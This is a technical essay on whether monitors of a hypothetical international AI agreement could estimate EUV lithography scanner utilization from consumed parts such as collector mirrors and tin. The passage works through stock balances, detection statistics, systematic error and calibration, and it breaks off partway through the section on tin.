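# Consumables and wear parts as indicators of EUV scanner utilization

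## EUV scanners and the problem of checking how much they are used

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner prints the finest layers of advanced computer chips onto wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lets it print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners that still print most of a chip's layers. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV scanners. Its customers include TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, whose factories make the processors that train and run large AI models and the memory chips that sit beside those processors.

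People who draft international agreements on AI are interested in EUV scanners. If states agreed to limit the production of advanced chips, somebody would have to check how much the chip factories ("fabs") were producing, and so how much they were using their scanners. A chipmaker or its government can declare a figure, but checking it without relying on the chipmaker's word is harder. One idea is to track wear and consumption. As a scanner prints, it uses up tin, its mirrors become less reflective, and it goes through other parts and materials. Anyone who could count those supplies might have a second record of how much the scanner had run.

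### From tin droplet to printed wafer

An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons and has about 100,000 components, as Tom's Hardware reported in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026). Much of that bulk is there to make the light and keep it from being lost on the way to the wafer.

An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. In the light source, a heated unit called the droplet generator releases tens of thousands of tin droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, the source vessel, where a carbon dioxide laser fires at each one. The laser turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma emits light at the required wavelength in every direction. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers part of this light and sends it to the illuminator, a set of mirrors that shapes the beam.

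Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels through a near-vacuum and is directed by mirrors instead of the lenses used in older scanners. The mask, or reticle, which carries the pattern for one layer, also reflects the light. Many chipmakers place a pellicle, a very thin membrane, in front of the mask to keep particles off it. A final group of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The scanner exposes one small rectangular field, shifts the wafer, and exposes the next. ASML rates its machines on a wafer of 96 full fields. At the NXE:3600D's rating of 160 wafers an hour, the scanner has 22.5 seconds to expose all 96 fields and swap wafers.

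Other machines then develop the resist, etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material on top, before the wafer returns to a scanner for its next layer. Chipmakers use EUV only for the most demanding layers, where it saves many steps. At the 7-nanometre generation, a chipmaker with only DUV machines needs up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware).

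A *wafer pass* is one exposure of one wafer for one layer. A wafer with 20 EUV layers needs 20 passes, possibly on 20 different scanners. The industry also uses this unit. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a 57 percent fall in energy use "per wafer pass" since 2018. The pass is a sensible unit for measuring wear too, because the twentieth pass of one wafer wears the light source about as much as the first pass of another.

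### What a scanner can do and what it does

*Utilization* is a fraction:

utilization = wafer passes made in a period ÷ wafer passes the scanner could have made in that period

*Declared utilization* is the figure that a chipmaker or state reports to a monitor. Both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction cause problems. The numerator is a problem because scanners of nearly identical design do very different amounts of work.

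The best public evidence of how heavily EUV scanners are used comes from ASML's conference slides. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) counts how many of ASML's NXE scanners exposed more than 500,000 wafers in a calendar year. There were none in 2018 or 2019, one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. ASML had shipped 127 machines of the relevant models by the start of 2022 and 181 by the end. Even if all 51 were among the 127 already shipped, 76 of those 127, or about 60 percent, did not exceed 500,000 wafers that year.

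The same slides give running totals of machines shipped and wafers exposed, which are enough to work out a rough average. The division in the table, which is not ASML's, uses the mean of each year's opening and closing fleet and treats every machine as working from the day it shipped.

| Year | NXE machines shipped by year's end | Wafers exposed in the year | Average per machine | Machines above 500,000 |
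|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 53 | 6 million | about 150,000 | 0 |
| 2020 | 85 | 16 million | about 230,000 | 1 |
| 2021 | 127 | 33 million | about 310,000 | 15 |
| 2022 | 181 | 52 million | about 340,000 | 51 |

The averages are probably too low for machines in steady production, because a new scanner spends months in installation and trials before it starts regular production. Some wafers in the totals may also come from older models that the machine count leaves out, which would make the averages too high. Neither error is likely to be large enough to hide the fact that the average more than doubled in three years, or that there was still a wide gap between a typical machine and a busy one in 2022.

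A scanner's utilization depends on the maximum used to calculate it. An NXE:3600D that ran at its rated 160 wafers an hour through all 8,760 hours of a year would make 1.4 million passes, but no machine does this. The best single day that Maas and colleagues report, in February 2022, came to just over 3,000 wafers, against 3,840 at the rated speed, and the best week averaged a little over 2,900 a day. A machine that kept up that week's pace for a year would make about 1.06 million passes. Half a million passes a year is therefore 36 percent utilization based on the rated speed and 47 percent based on the best week.

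Sixty percent utilization means about 840,000 passes a year when measured against the rated maximum, but about 635,000 when measured against the best-week pace. Two engineers could honestly report the same percentage and differ by about 200,000 passes per machine per year, so a monitor could miss a lot of production. The rated maximum also assumes a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre of wafer, and a layer that needs more light takes longer to print. It would be better for an agreement to require the number of passes and for the percentage to be calculated from that.

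The maximum throughput of EUV scanners also keeps rising. The successor model, the NXE:3800E, has a specification of at least 220 wafers an hour, which ASML reached with faster mask and wafer stages, a stronger laser and a higher droplet rate. The higher droplet rate also affects any estimate of scanner use based on tin consumption. ASML now quotes 230 wafers an hour. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the roadmap, the NXE:3800E first shipped at 195 and customers can upgrade it to 230. Over a full year at the rated speed, the upgrade adds another 300,000 passes, while the machine stays in place and keeps its serial number. Models due from about 2027 should reach 260 wafers an hour, and those planned for around 2030 more than 300.

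Fleets are also becoming mixed. ASML's newer High NA scanners, whose optics take in a wider cone of light and so print finer detail, had run more than 400,000 wafers for customers by the end of 2025. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* reported in July 2026 that Intel was using them to make some of its laptop processors. A single figure for passes per scanner will not fit such a fleet.

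### How many scanners exist

The most recent public count, 314 EUV scanners in use and 26 retired, comes from ASML, which drew it up to defend itself. In April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leadership whether one of its scanners might have reached China, where export controls forbid their sale. ASML responded with a document entitled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which it circulated among officials in Washington. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the document, and other outlets took the figures from Bloomberg, including TechSpot in Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*.

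The counts of 314 and 26, which sum to 340, agree with what ASML had published before. Maas and colleagues reported 181 machines shipped by the end of 2022, and ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025. If it shipped at that yearly rate from the start of 2023 until April 2026, it added about 160, for a total near 340. The match is closer than such a rough estimate would usually give, since the 181 omits the earliest models and the steady rate is an assumption. Still, a badly wrong count would be unlikely to match this well.

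ASML expects to build at least 60 EUV scanners in 2026 and at least 80 a year after that, as Jacobs reported in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*. Eighty scanners would be a quarter of the number now in use. TSMC has the largest fleet of standard, lower-aperture scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*.

Finding 314 machines is not especially hard for a monitor. Each one is shipped in pieces on several planes, and ASML says customers cannot move it without the company's help. Senior American officials say ASML sent EUV-related equipment to China, which ASML denies, but the officials have produced no evidence of a working scanner there.

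### Why a monitor would want to know utilization

Knowing where a scanner is does not show how much it is used. In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker has 20 scanners, each able to make 1,000,000 passes a year, which is roughly the best weekly pace of 2022 sustained all year. It declares 60 percent utilization, or 12 million passes, but the scanners actually run at 90 percent and make 18 million. At 20 EUV layers per wafer, the 6 million undeclared passes are enough for 300,000 wafers, which would yield well over ten million large AI processors even after generous losses to defects.

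An inspector who counted the scanners would find the declared 20. To get the same hidden output from machines that really ran at 60 percent, the chipmaker would have to acquire ten more and hide them, which is much harder than running the existing machines more.

A reliable figure for passes would give inspectors an upper limit on the number of wafers that could have left the fab, which they could compare with the wafers and chips on record. If the passes greatly exceeded what the recorded output required, some wafers would be missing from the records.

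A ceiling on a fab's EUV passes would not by itself show how many AI processors it made, because the fab prints smartphone chips on the same scanners and a pass looks the same in either case. The monitor would also need to know what the fab was printing and how many EUV layers each product had. A chipmaker could hide surplus passes by declaring more layers than its wafers carry. Counting EUV passes would also miss chips made with DUV machines alone, a slower method that the Chinese foundry SMIC has used to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei.

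Every scanner keeps a log, and according to ASML's document, the fleet is in constant contact with the company, which can detect any interruption or abnormal behaviour. For a monitor who trusts ASML and has its cooperation, these records would be a better source than consumables and wear parts. But the dispute in Washington began when ASML told officials what its records showed and some of them did not believe it. A government that distrusts ASML, the Netherlands, or the chipmaker's own state would want some evidence that does not come from the scanner's own records.

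### What published proposals would monitor

The fullest draft of a relevant treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid large training runs and bring AI chips into monitored data centres. It can only work if no one builds up a secret supply of chips, a problem that Article VI addresses.

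Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor the factories that make AI chips and "key inputs to chip production". Monitoring would start at fabrication, cover logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing and packaging, and follow every new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could transfer chips to one another fairly freely, but they would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council to transfer chipmaking equipment, because a fab can add to a country's stock of chips for many years. The Council could also cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could build up a reserve and then leave the treaty.

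Utilization bears most directly on the annual cap. Scher and colleagues would enforce the cap by tracking chips as plants produce them, and they are optimistic about this because the industry is so concentrated. They estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and that probably only two or three plants support the process most AI chips use. They may well be right that inspectors could watch so few plants. Checking inputs as well would matter if inspectors had only partial access or if wafers could leave a plant unobserved.

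Scher and colleagues name EUV machines as an example of a key input. Neither the article nor its notes mention the parts and materials that keep the machines running. The phrase "key inputs" could cover a replacement mirror, but they leave the monitoring methods to an annex not yet written. Article V counts a broken AI chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction and prohibits salvaging its components without permission, but no similar rule covers the scanners.

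In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the range of verification tools and grade each for feasibility. One tool, related to counting parts, is tracking "raw materials and component parts" along the chip supply chain, from raw materials through EUV machines to cleanroom components. They give it a medium grade, with one to three years of preparation. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work.

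Scher and Thiergart's doubt about tracking supplies applies much more to some supplies than to others. Tin has many buyers outside chipmaking. Collector mirrors are used only in EUV scanners, so tracking them should be much less ambiguous, although the scanners make phone chips as well as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking mainly as a way to discover secret production, and they do not discuss using it to measure how heavily a known fab is used.

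Scher and Thiergart propose inspecting known fabs with human visitors, cameras and interviews, partly to check that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims. They consider this highly feasible within a year and briefly note that it would include inventory audits. An auditor who counted spare parts on two dates, and knew what had arrived in between, could calculate how many the fab had used. Scher and Thiergart do not propose this calculation or say which inventories they mean.

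*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including the inspection of chip factories. It suggests that inspectors use a plant's floor area, or its number of lithography machines, to bound the number of chips it could make. This method is sound, but it would not expose the false declaration by the invented chipmaker with 20 scanners. The bound there is 20 million passes a year, which is above both the declared 12 million and the true 18 million. The paper's discussion of inspections does not cover what the machines consume.

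They do, however, apply the right kind of reasoning to other things. They suggest that an agency watching customs records should take notice if a region imports far more high-performance chips than its declared facilities could need. They would estimate how much work a data centre does from the electricity it receives. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar check for data centres, comparing the power a site draws with the power its declared chips should need.

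In each case, someone declares an amount of activity, and an outsider measures what the activity consumed. This check works only if the outsider knows how much input a unit of activity takes and can be sure of seeing all of it. The economists, for example, could not directly tell an exaggerated growth rate from real growth in an economy that was becoming more energy-efficient.

EUV scanners look like a promising place to try estimating use from consumables and wear parts, because a chipmaker cannot run a scanner for long without replacing some of them. Droplet generators run out of tin and collectors lose reflectivity, and few firms can supply new ones. The question is whether purchases of these parts can confirm the scanner use that a chipmaker declares.

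## How a count of replaced parts becomes an estimate of wafers exposed

To estimate how much a fab's scanners have run, a monitor who can see the parts store but not the scanners' logs needs to know how many parts the scanners used up and how many wafer passes one part lasts.

passes made ≈ parts used × passes per part

An auditor can count the replaced parts by ordinary stocktaking. The number of wafers exposed per part is much harder to determine, and most of the error in the estimate comes from it.

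### Counting the parts used

The auditor works out consumption from a *stock balance*:

parts used = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock

The opening and closing stocks are counts of unused parts on the shelf at the start and end of the period. Removals are unused parts that leave the stock without being installed, such as a spare sent to a sister plant. A fab that starts the year with 5 spare collectors, receives 14, sends 1 elsewhere and ends the year with 6 has used 5 + 14 − 1 − 6 = 12. If the fab is adding scanners, the auditor has to subtract the parts that went into the new machines, because those replaced nothing.

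The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the same calculation. It starts with the beginning inventory, adds increases, subtracts decreases and the ending inventory, and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". In a store of countable items the remainder should be zero, and any other result points to a problem. With scanner parts the remainder is the consumption itself, so there is no expected value to check it against, and a collector that the fab sold without recording the sale would be counted as worn out.

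Inspectors could fix that by also counting the worn parts. A part delivered without a record would be harder to catch, because the fab could install it and throw it away without changing any of the four figures. Such hidden stock is probably the most serious threat to the method, but the estimate has large errors even when every part is recorded.

### Converting pulses into passes

The parts of the light source wear with each shot. Whenever the laser hits a tin droplet, some tin and some fast ions reach the collector, so engineers measure a collector's life in gigapulses (billions of laser-on-tin pulses) and not in wafers. Getting from pulses to passes takes two steps:

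passes per part = life in pulses ÷ pulses per pass

pulses per pass = pulse rate × exposure time

Exposure time here means only the time the laser is firing. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (Van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) describes an ASML source that fires 50,000 times a second for about 100 milliseconds to expose one field, then pauses for several milliseconds while the wafer moves. That is about 5,000 pulses a field, or 480,000 for a wafer of 96 fields.

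The time needed to expose a wafer depends mostly on the *dose*, the light energy that the photoresist must receive, in millijoules per square centimetre. ASML gives two speeds for its NXE:3400C scanner, at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and at least 135 at a dose of 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds a wafer. If moving and swapping wafers takes equally long in both cases, the extra 5.5 seconds are the time needed to deliver the extra 10 millijoules. Exposure then takes about 11 seconds at the lower dose and 16.5 at the higher one, and overhead adds about 10 seconds to each. At 50,000 pulses a second, exposing a wafer once takes roughly 550,000 pulses at a dose of 20 and 820,000 at a dose of 30.

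Hosler's *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, presented before EUV reached mass production, describes a capacity model from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries that gives a similar result. The model's first five days total about 8,070 wafers and 6.7 gigapulses, or 830,000 pulses a wafer. This is close to the ASML figure partly by luck, because Hosler's base case has a dose of 40 and 127 smaller exposures per wafer. The three estimates still range from 480,000 to 830,000 pulses a wafer, which is wide for a number that a monitor would have to divide by.

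Dose complicates this conversion because the fab chooses it. Chen (2025), in *EUV Resist Degradation with Outgassing at Higher Doses*, notes that fabs can raise the dose to suppress the random variation caused by too few photons. SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, reports that a TSMC patent application gives target doses of 30 to 45. Finer patterns need higher doses, and according to another SemiWiki article, a scanner with a 375-watt source exposes only 80 wafers an hour at a dose of 80.

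The parts wear with each pulse, so a count of replacements measures the number of passes multiplied by the dose. The hypothetical chipmaker that makes 18 million passes a year but declares 12 million could therefore hide the difference by exposing at a dose of 30 and declaring 45. The declared and actual production would take the same number of pulses and wear out the same number of collectors, and both doses fall within the range in TSMC's patent application. A monitor would need to check the dose separately, perhaps by testing the resist on sample wafers.

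Estimates of scanner output based on purchases are ambiguous in a similar way. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, started from a March 2026 filing in which the memory maker SK Hynix disclosed an order for nearly 12 trillion won of EUV equipment, which he took to be about 40 scanners. He assumed that 20 of them would add 100,000 wafers a month of a memory chip with five EUV layers, and that the company had bought no more than it needed. On those assumptions, each machine makes fewer than about 50 passes an hour if it is up 80 percent of the time. But he could not tell from the order whether high doses were slowing the machines or the machines were idle much of the time.

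Upgrades also change the conversion because they change how much light each pulse delivers, and a monitor who missed such a change would badly misjudge the number of wafers exposed. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues describe a source that produces 250 watts from 50,000 pulses a second, or 5 millijoules a pulse. Heise's *EUV Lithography*, a 2026 article, gives 600 watts as the starting point for ASML's latest research and 50,000 droplets a second for current machines, which would be 12 millijoules a pulse. That is probably a little high, since Maas and colleagues list a faster droplet rate among the changes in the NXE:3800E. At the same dose, a pass at 600 watts needs fewer than half as many pulses as one at 250 watts. ASML's planned 1,000-watt source doubles the droplet rate to 100,000, so each pulse would deliver 10 millijoules and a pass would need about 20 percent more pulses than at 600 watts.

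The collector also dims as it ages, so the scanner has to fire more pulses for the same dose. Panici and Ruzic write in *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources* that the industry considers a collector finished when its reflectivity has fallen to half that of a new one. If the decline is steady, the collector reflects on average 75 percent of what it did when new, so it yields three quarters of the passes that the simple division gives. A collector that lasted 1,000 gigapulses, the industry target Panici and Ruzic cite, would make about 1.2 million passes at 820,000 pulses each if it stayed clean, and about 900,000 with this dimming.

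### The reference fleet

The invented chipmaker's 20 scanners, the *reference fleet*, are a convenient test of the method. Assume that each collector lasts 1,000,000 passes, a round number close to the 900,000 calculated above, and that the fab never reuses a worn one.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| Passes a year | 12 million | 18 million |
| Collectors used a year | 12 | 18 |

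The monitor expects 12 collector replacements and finds 18. Whether the six extra are evidence of undeclared use depends on how far the count could vary from 12 in a fleet used as declared.

### Errors that shrink with more data

The number of collectors replaced each year varies partly by chance. If collectors fail without warning and an old one is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one (memoryless failure), the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of its average. For an average of 12, the standard deviation is about 3.5, so an excess of six is less than two standard deviations. A fleet used exactly as reported would still need 18 or more collectors in about 6 percent of years.

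An inspectorate would not accuse a state on evidence like that. The IAEA generally keeps its chance of a false alarm small, for example 1 percent. At 1 percent, the monitor could raise an alarm only at 22 collectors or more, and a fleet actually running at 90 percent would use that many in only about one year in five. If the monitor adds up the counts over several years and keeps the same 1 percent limit, the chance of detection rises to about 63 percent over three years and 87 percent over five. In five years, though, the chipmaker would have made 30 million undeclared passes, enough for 1.5 million wafers with 20 EUV layers each.

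Real parts are replaced more regularly than they would be if they failed at random. A collector loses reflectivity gradually, and Hosler's model treats its replacement as scheduled work, although it lists failures of droplet generators and drive lasers as unscheduled. *The Second Order Terms of the Variance Curves for Some Queueing Output Processes* (2013) restates the standard result that, for parts that wear out at a fairly predictable age, the spread of a long-run count is roughly the relative variation in part life times the square root of the average count. If lives vary by 20 percent, the spread on an expected count of 12 is 0.2 × 3.5, or about 0.7, so an excess of six replacements would be more than eight times the spread and very unlikely to be chance.

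The formula behind that figure holds when each machine uses many parts, but the declared use of a scanner in the reference fleet is only 0.6 of a collector's life a year. Whether a scanner needs a new collector this year depends mainly on how worn the old one was in January. If the monitor does not know that, each accurately declared scanner has a 60 percent chance of a replacement and a 40 percent chance of none, and the spread across 20 scanners is √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.2 collectors. To reduce the spread to 0.7 or below, inspectors would have to measure the wear of every installed collector at the start and end of the year and count fractions of a life. A baseline that covered only the spares on the shelf would lose much of the advantage of regular wear.

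| How collectors fail and what the monitor measures | Spread on 12 | Chance of detecting the reference fleet in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless failures | 3.5 | about 20 percent |
| Regular wear, starting wear unknown | 2.2 | about 60 percent |
| Regular wear, installed parts measured | 0.7 | over 99 percent |

The figures in the last column limit false alarms to at most 1 percent of honest years. They also assume that the monitor knows exactly how many passes a collector lasts, which no monitor would.

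### Errors that do not shrink

Suppose the true life of a collector differs by 30 percent from the assumed 1,000,000 passes. If collectors last 1.3 million passes, the declared 12 million passes use up about 9 collectors. If they last 700,000, the number is about 17, and in that case an honest chipmaker would look almost exactly like the dishonest one the monitor is trying to catch. The opposite mistake is just as bad, because a fleet making 18 million passes with collectors that last 1.3 million uses about 14, close enough to 12 to escape notice.

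The error could be larger than 30 percent. Dose alone can change the number of passes per part by more than that, and Panici and Ruzic show collector decay rates that differ by a factor of ten between two sets of ASML data. Errors in nuclear accountancy are much smaller. The IAEA's published values for the uncertainty in closing a material balance are 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment plants and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing.

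Counting for longer or counting more scanners does not reduce this kind of error. Over ten years, the honest fleet with short-lived collectors uses 171 of them where the monitor expected 120, and the ratio has not changed. According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which stays constant throughout the series.

More data can even give false comfort. *On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy*, a conference paper on nuclear safeguards, studied tests that update after every inventory and sound an alarm when the evidence crosses a threshold. When the evaluator did not know the size of the systematic error, and that error was at least as large as the random error, the average wait for an alarm tended towards infinity. When the evaluator knew its size, the alarm came no sooner with a steady loss of material than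 with no loss. Undeclared use of scanners at a constant rate is a similarly steady signal, and it is easy to mistake for a slightly wrong estimate of how long parts last.

It is possible to work out how much cheating a given error would cover. If the monitor knows the life of a part only to within a fraction *e* either way, and chance plays no role, it can be sure of catching the chipmaker only when

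true passes ÷ declared passes > (1 + *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

With an error of 30 percent, the right-hand side is 1.86, so the reference fleet could declare 60 percent utilization and run at 100 percent without certain detection. With an error of 20 percent, the limit is 1.5, which is exactly the ratio by which the fleet actually cheated. With an error of 10 percent, a fleet that declared 60 percent could still run at about 73 percent. The method can therefore expose a large false declaration but not a modest one, even when applied carefully.

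### Calibration

Reducing a systematic error requires measuring something whose true value is already known. The IAEA does this with reference standards, adjusts for the bias it finds, and calls whatever remains *residual bias*. For scanners, the standard would be a group of machines whose passes somebody had counted independently, for instance by watching every wafer go in and out for a year or two. Dividing those passes by the number of parts the machines used would give passes per part without requiring pulse rates or decay curves.

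Estimating the average collector life would take long observation. If lives vary by 20 percent, the average of four collectors is accurate to about 10 percent and the average of 16 to about 5 percent. Sixteen collectors last 16 million passes in total, or 27 scanner-years at the declared rate of the reference fleet. If a collector's chance of failing did not depend on its age, accuracy to about 10 percent would take 100 collectors and about 167 scanner-years. Measuring wear partway through each collector's life would take much less time than waiting for it to fail.

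The result would hold only for scanners like the ones observed. A calibration on an NXE:3600D at a dose of 30 would be wrong for an NXE:3800E at 45, and a new source or a better collector would require a new calibration. It would be better to calibrate parts per gigapulse for each model and then use each layer's dose to convert to passes, so that a recipe change at the fab would not invalidate the calibration. The monitor would still need the dose from the fab or from its own sampling.

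A chipmaker that knows which scanners are the standard also has reason to replace their collectors early, which would make collectors look short-lived and leave room for undeclared passes on the other machines. Early replacement would not look odd, because Panici and Ruzic mention both a 40 percent and a 50 percent drop in reflectivity as the point at which a collector is due for replacement. The monitor could make this harder by choosing the observed scanners at random and rotating them without notice. It could also compare chipmakers with one another, since one that used 50 percent more parts per declared pass than its competitors would need to explain why. That comparison fails if several of them are cheating by similar amounts.

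### What makes a part worth counting

The arithmetic also suggests what to look for in candidates other than the collector. Most importantly, consumption should rise in proportion to passes. If a scanner uses something up at the same rate when idle, its consumption indicates little more than that the machine is switched on. A part that wears with each pulse is better, though converting pulses to passes requires knowing the dose.

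Parts with short lives reduce the random error in the estimate because they are replaced more often. If a part lasted 100,000 passes, the reference fleet would replace 120 a year instead of 12. Even with memoryless failures, the standard deviation would be about 11, or 9 percent of the count, compared with 29 percent for 12 replacements. Calibration would also be ten times faster. A short life would not, however, correct a mistaken estimate of how long the part lasts in another operator's fab.

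The remaining requirements concern the stock balance. Only one or two firms should make the part, so that the monitor can check the fab's delivery records against the makers' sales records, which is impossible for a material that hundreds of dealers sell. The part should have no substitute, and repair should be impossible or visible, because a fab that cleans and refits an old part gets more passes out of it without a new delivery. Finally, the part should be hard to store. The reference fleet needs only six undeclared collectors a year, so 30 hidden before the first inspection would cover five years of cheating. If the part spoiled within months, the fab would need regular deliveries.

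## Tin and the droplet generator

An EUV scanner needs tin to make light, but its tin use mostly reflects how long the machine was on. The droplet generator keeps the stream going between exposures, and probably through much of the scanner's idle time as well. If it released droplets only when the scanner needed light, a fab's tin purchases would rise and fall with its wafer passes, apart from differences in dose.

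### From a tin bar to a flash of light

*Refill and replacement method for droplet generator*, a TSMC patent (Tu, Chang et al., 2021), describes a steel reservoir that takes a solid bar of tin. Heaters melt the bar, which turns liquid at 232°C, and a gas such as argon pushes the melt into a thin tube with a nozzle at the end. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, ASML, 2019) shows droplets from a nozzle 5.5 micrometres wide, at a pressure of about 70 atmospheres.

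The tin leaves the nozzle as a continuous jet. A vibrating element breaks the jet at regular intervals into droplets that are at first far too small to use. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the jet sheds 5 million of these a second. They merge in flight, about 100 at a time, into 50,000 full-sized droplets a second, spaced 1.5 millimetres apart. The plasma from one droplet can deform the next, so a stronger source needs a faster stream to keep the droplets far enough apart.

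In Fomenkov's slides, the droplets are 27 micrometres across and travel at 80 metres a second. The laser hits each one twice. A pre-pulse spreads the droplet into a thin target about 400 micrometres wide, which matches the width of the main pulse's beam, and the main pulse then turns the target into plasma. According to Fomenkov and colleagues, sources without a pre-pulse converted about 1 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, while later ones with a pre-pulse and better lasers converted more than 5 percent.

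Some of the spent tin lands on the collector, and some reacts with hydrogen in the source vessel to form stannane, a gas that pumps remove. Tu and colleagues describe a heated cover around the collector, with vanes where tin vapour condenses and then runs down to drain holes. Droplets that the laser misses fly into a catcher.

### How much tin a scanner uses

A droplet 30 micrometres across has a volume of about 14,000 cubic micrometres. Liquid tin weighs about 7 grams per cubic centimetre, so the droplet weighs about 0.1 microgram. At 60,000 droplets a second, a continuous stream uses about 6 milligrams a second, or half a kilogram a day and 190 kilograms a year.

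Droplet size and rate both vary between machines. Heise gives 50,000 droplets a second for current scanners, but *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives 60,000 for the 600-watt source, ASML's strongest in industrial use. Size affects tin use more than rate does, because a droplet's weight rises with the cube of its diameter.

| Droplet diameter | Droplets a second | Tin per scanner a year | Tin for 314 scanners a year |
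|---|---|---|---|
| 27 micrometres | 50,000 | about 110 kg | about 36 tonnes |
| 30 micrometres | 60,000 | about 190 kg | about 59 tonnes |
| 30 micrometres | 100,000 | about 310 kg | about 98 tonnes |
| 25 micrometres | 100,000 | about 180 kg | about 57 tonnes |

The world's mines produce roughly 300,000 tonnes of tin a year, so the 60 tonnes that EUV scanners use is about one part in 5,000. Even if every scanner doubled its use, the change would not be noticeable in trade figures. A year's supply for one scanner would fill two or three buckets.

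The last two rows of the table concern ASML's planned 1,000-watt source. ASML announced in February 2026 that it had tested the source in San Diego. It strikes each droplet with three pulses, two to shape the tin and one to make the plasma. The new droplet generator is still in development and years from sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. Heise reports that ASML wants the source ready for mass production by 2030, at 330 wafers an hour, but could not yet confirm whether owners can fit it to existing scanners.

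At van Gerven's pulse rate, the 600-watt source delivers as much light per pulse as the 1,000-watt source would, so a wafer pass would need the same number of pulses on either. Heise's lower rate implies that the 1,000-watt source would need 20 percent more. Tin use is harder to predict because the droplets may shrink. If they stay the same size, the new source would use two thirds more tin an hour.

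Fomenkov's images show one nozzle, at almost the same pressure, producing 30,000 droplets a second of 37 micrometres and 50,000 a second of 31 micrometres. Both streams work out at about 5.5 milligrams of tin a second, because the nozzle width and jet speed set the flow and the vibration only changes how the jet divides. Gigaphoton, a Japanese firm that was developing a rival light source, had cut its droplets from 30 micrometres to 20 by 2014, reducing the mass of each by 70 percent. A monitor therefore could not calculate tin use from the droplet rate alone, and an upgrade could raise or lower tin use.

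### Whether the stream stops when the scanner does

The scanner uses light in bursts. Even an NXE:3400C printing continuously at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² uses no light for about 10 of the 26.7 seconds it spends on each wafer. If the droplet stream runs throughout, about 38 percent of the droplets go unused.

The clearest evidence that the droplet generator runs throughout is *EUV light source with subsystem(s) for maintaining LPP drive laser output* (Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2014), a patent held by Cymer, the San Diego company that ASML bought for its light sources. The inventors wanted the laser to keep firing between bursts, because its mirrors distort as they cool and warm up again. But hitting droplets during that time would needlessly throw debris at the collector, so one version delays the pulses to miss them. At 40,000 a second, the droplets arrive 25 microseconds apart, and a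 delay of about 12.5 microseconds sends the pulse through the gap. Other versions move the laser's focus or push the droplets aside with an electric field or a gas flow. The generator "may continue to produce droplets uninterrupted", which avoids stopping and restarting it. According to the patent, the periods when the scanner needs no light include wafer changes, measurements and some maintenance.

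A patent doesn't prove that anyone built the design, but descriptions of real sources agree with this one. Fomenkov and colleagues write that the generator supplies "a constant stream" while a controller turns the laser bursts on and off, and Fomenkov's slides show a droplet catcher on the vessel of a production scanner. Tu and colleagues, writing for a customer rather than the manufacturer, mention that the laser may deliberately be made to miss some droplets. The droplets therefore almost certainly keep flowing when the laser pauses for seconds or minutes.

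Whether the jet keeps running through longer gaps is less certain. A fab with no wafers for a scanner over a weekend could release the gas pressure and stop the jet, but droplets vary in speed and direction when a generator starts up, so tin lands on sensors and other parts of the source (Dijksman, Hultermans and colleagues, 2015, *Radiation Source and Lithographic Apparatus*, an ASML patent application). According to Tu and colleagues, the nozzle also clogs more badly if the generator cools below about 150°C, and cooling it to room temperature and reheating it takes hours. An operator would probably leave the jet running if more wafers were due that afternoon, but probably not if none were due for a month.

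The effect on the reference fleet depends on how many idle hours the tin stream keeps running. The table assumes 20 scanners at 190 kilograms of tin a year each and defines utilization as the share of hours spent working.

| Idle hours with the stream on | Tin at the declared 60 percent | Tin at the true 90 percent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 tonnes | 3.7 tonnes | none |
| Half | 3.0 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes | 19 percent |
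| None | 2.2 tonnes | 3.4 tonnes | 50 percent |

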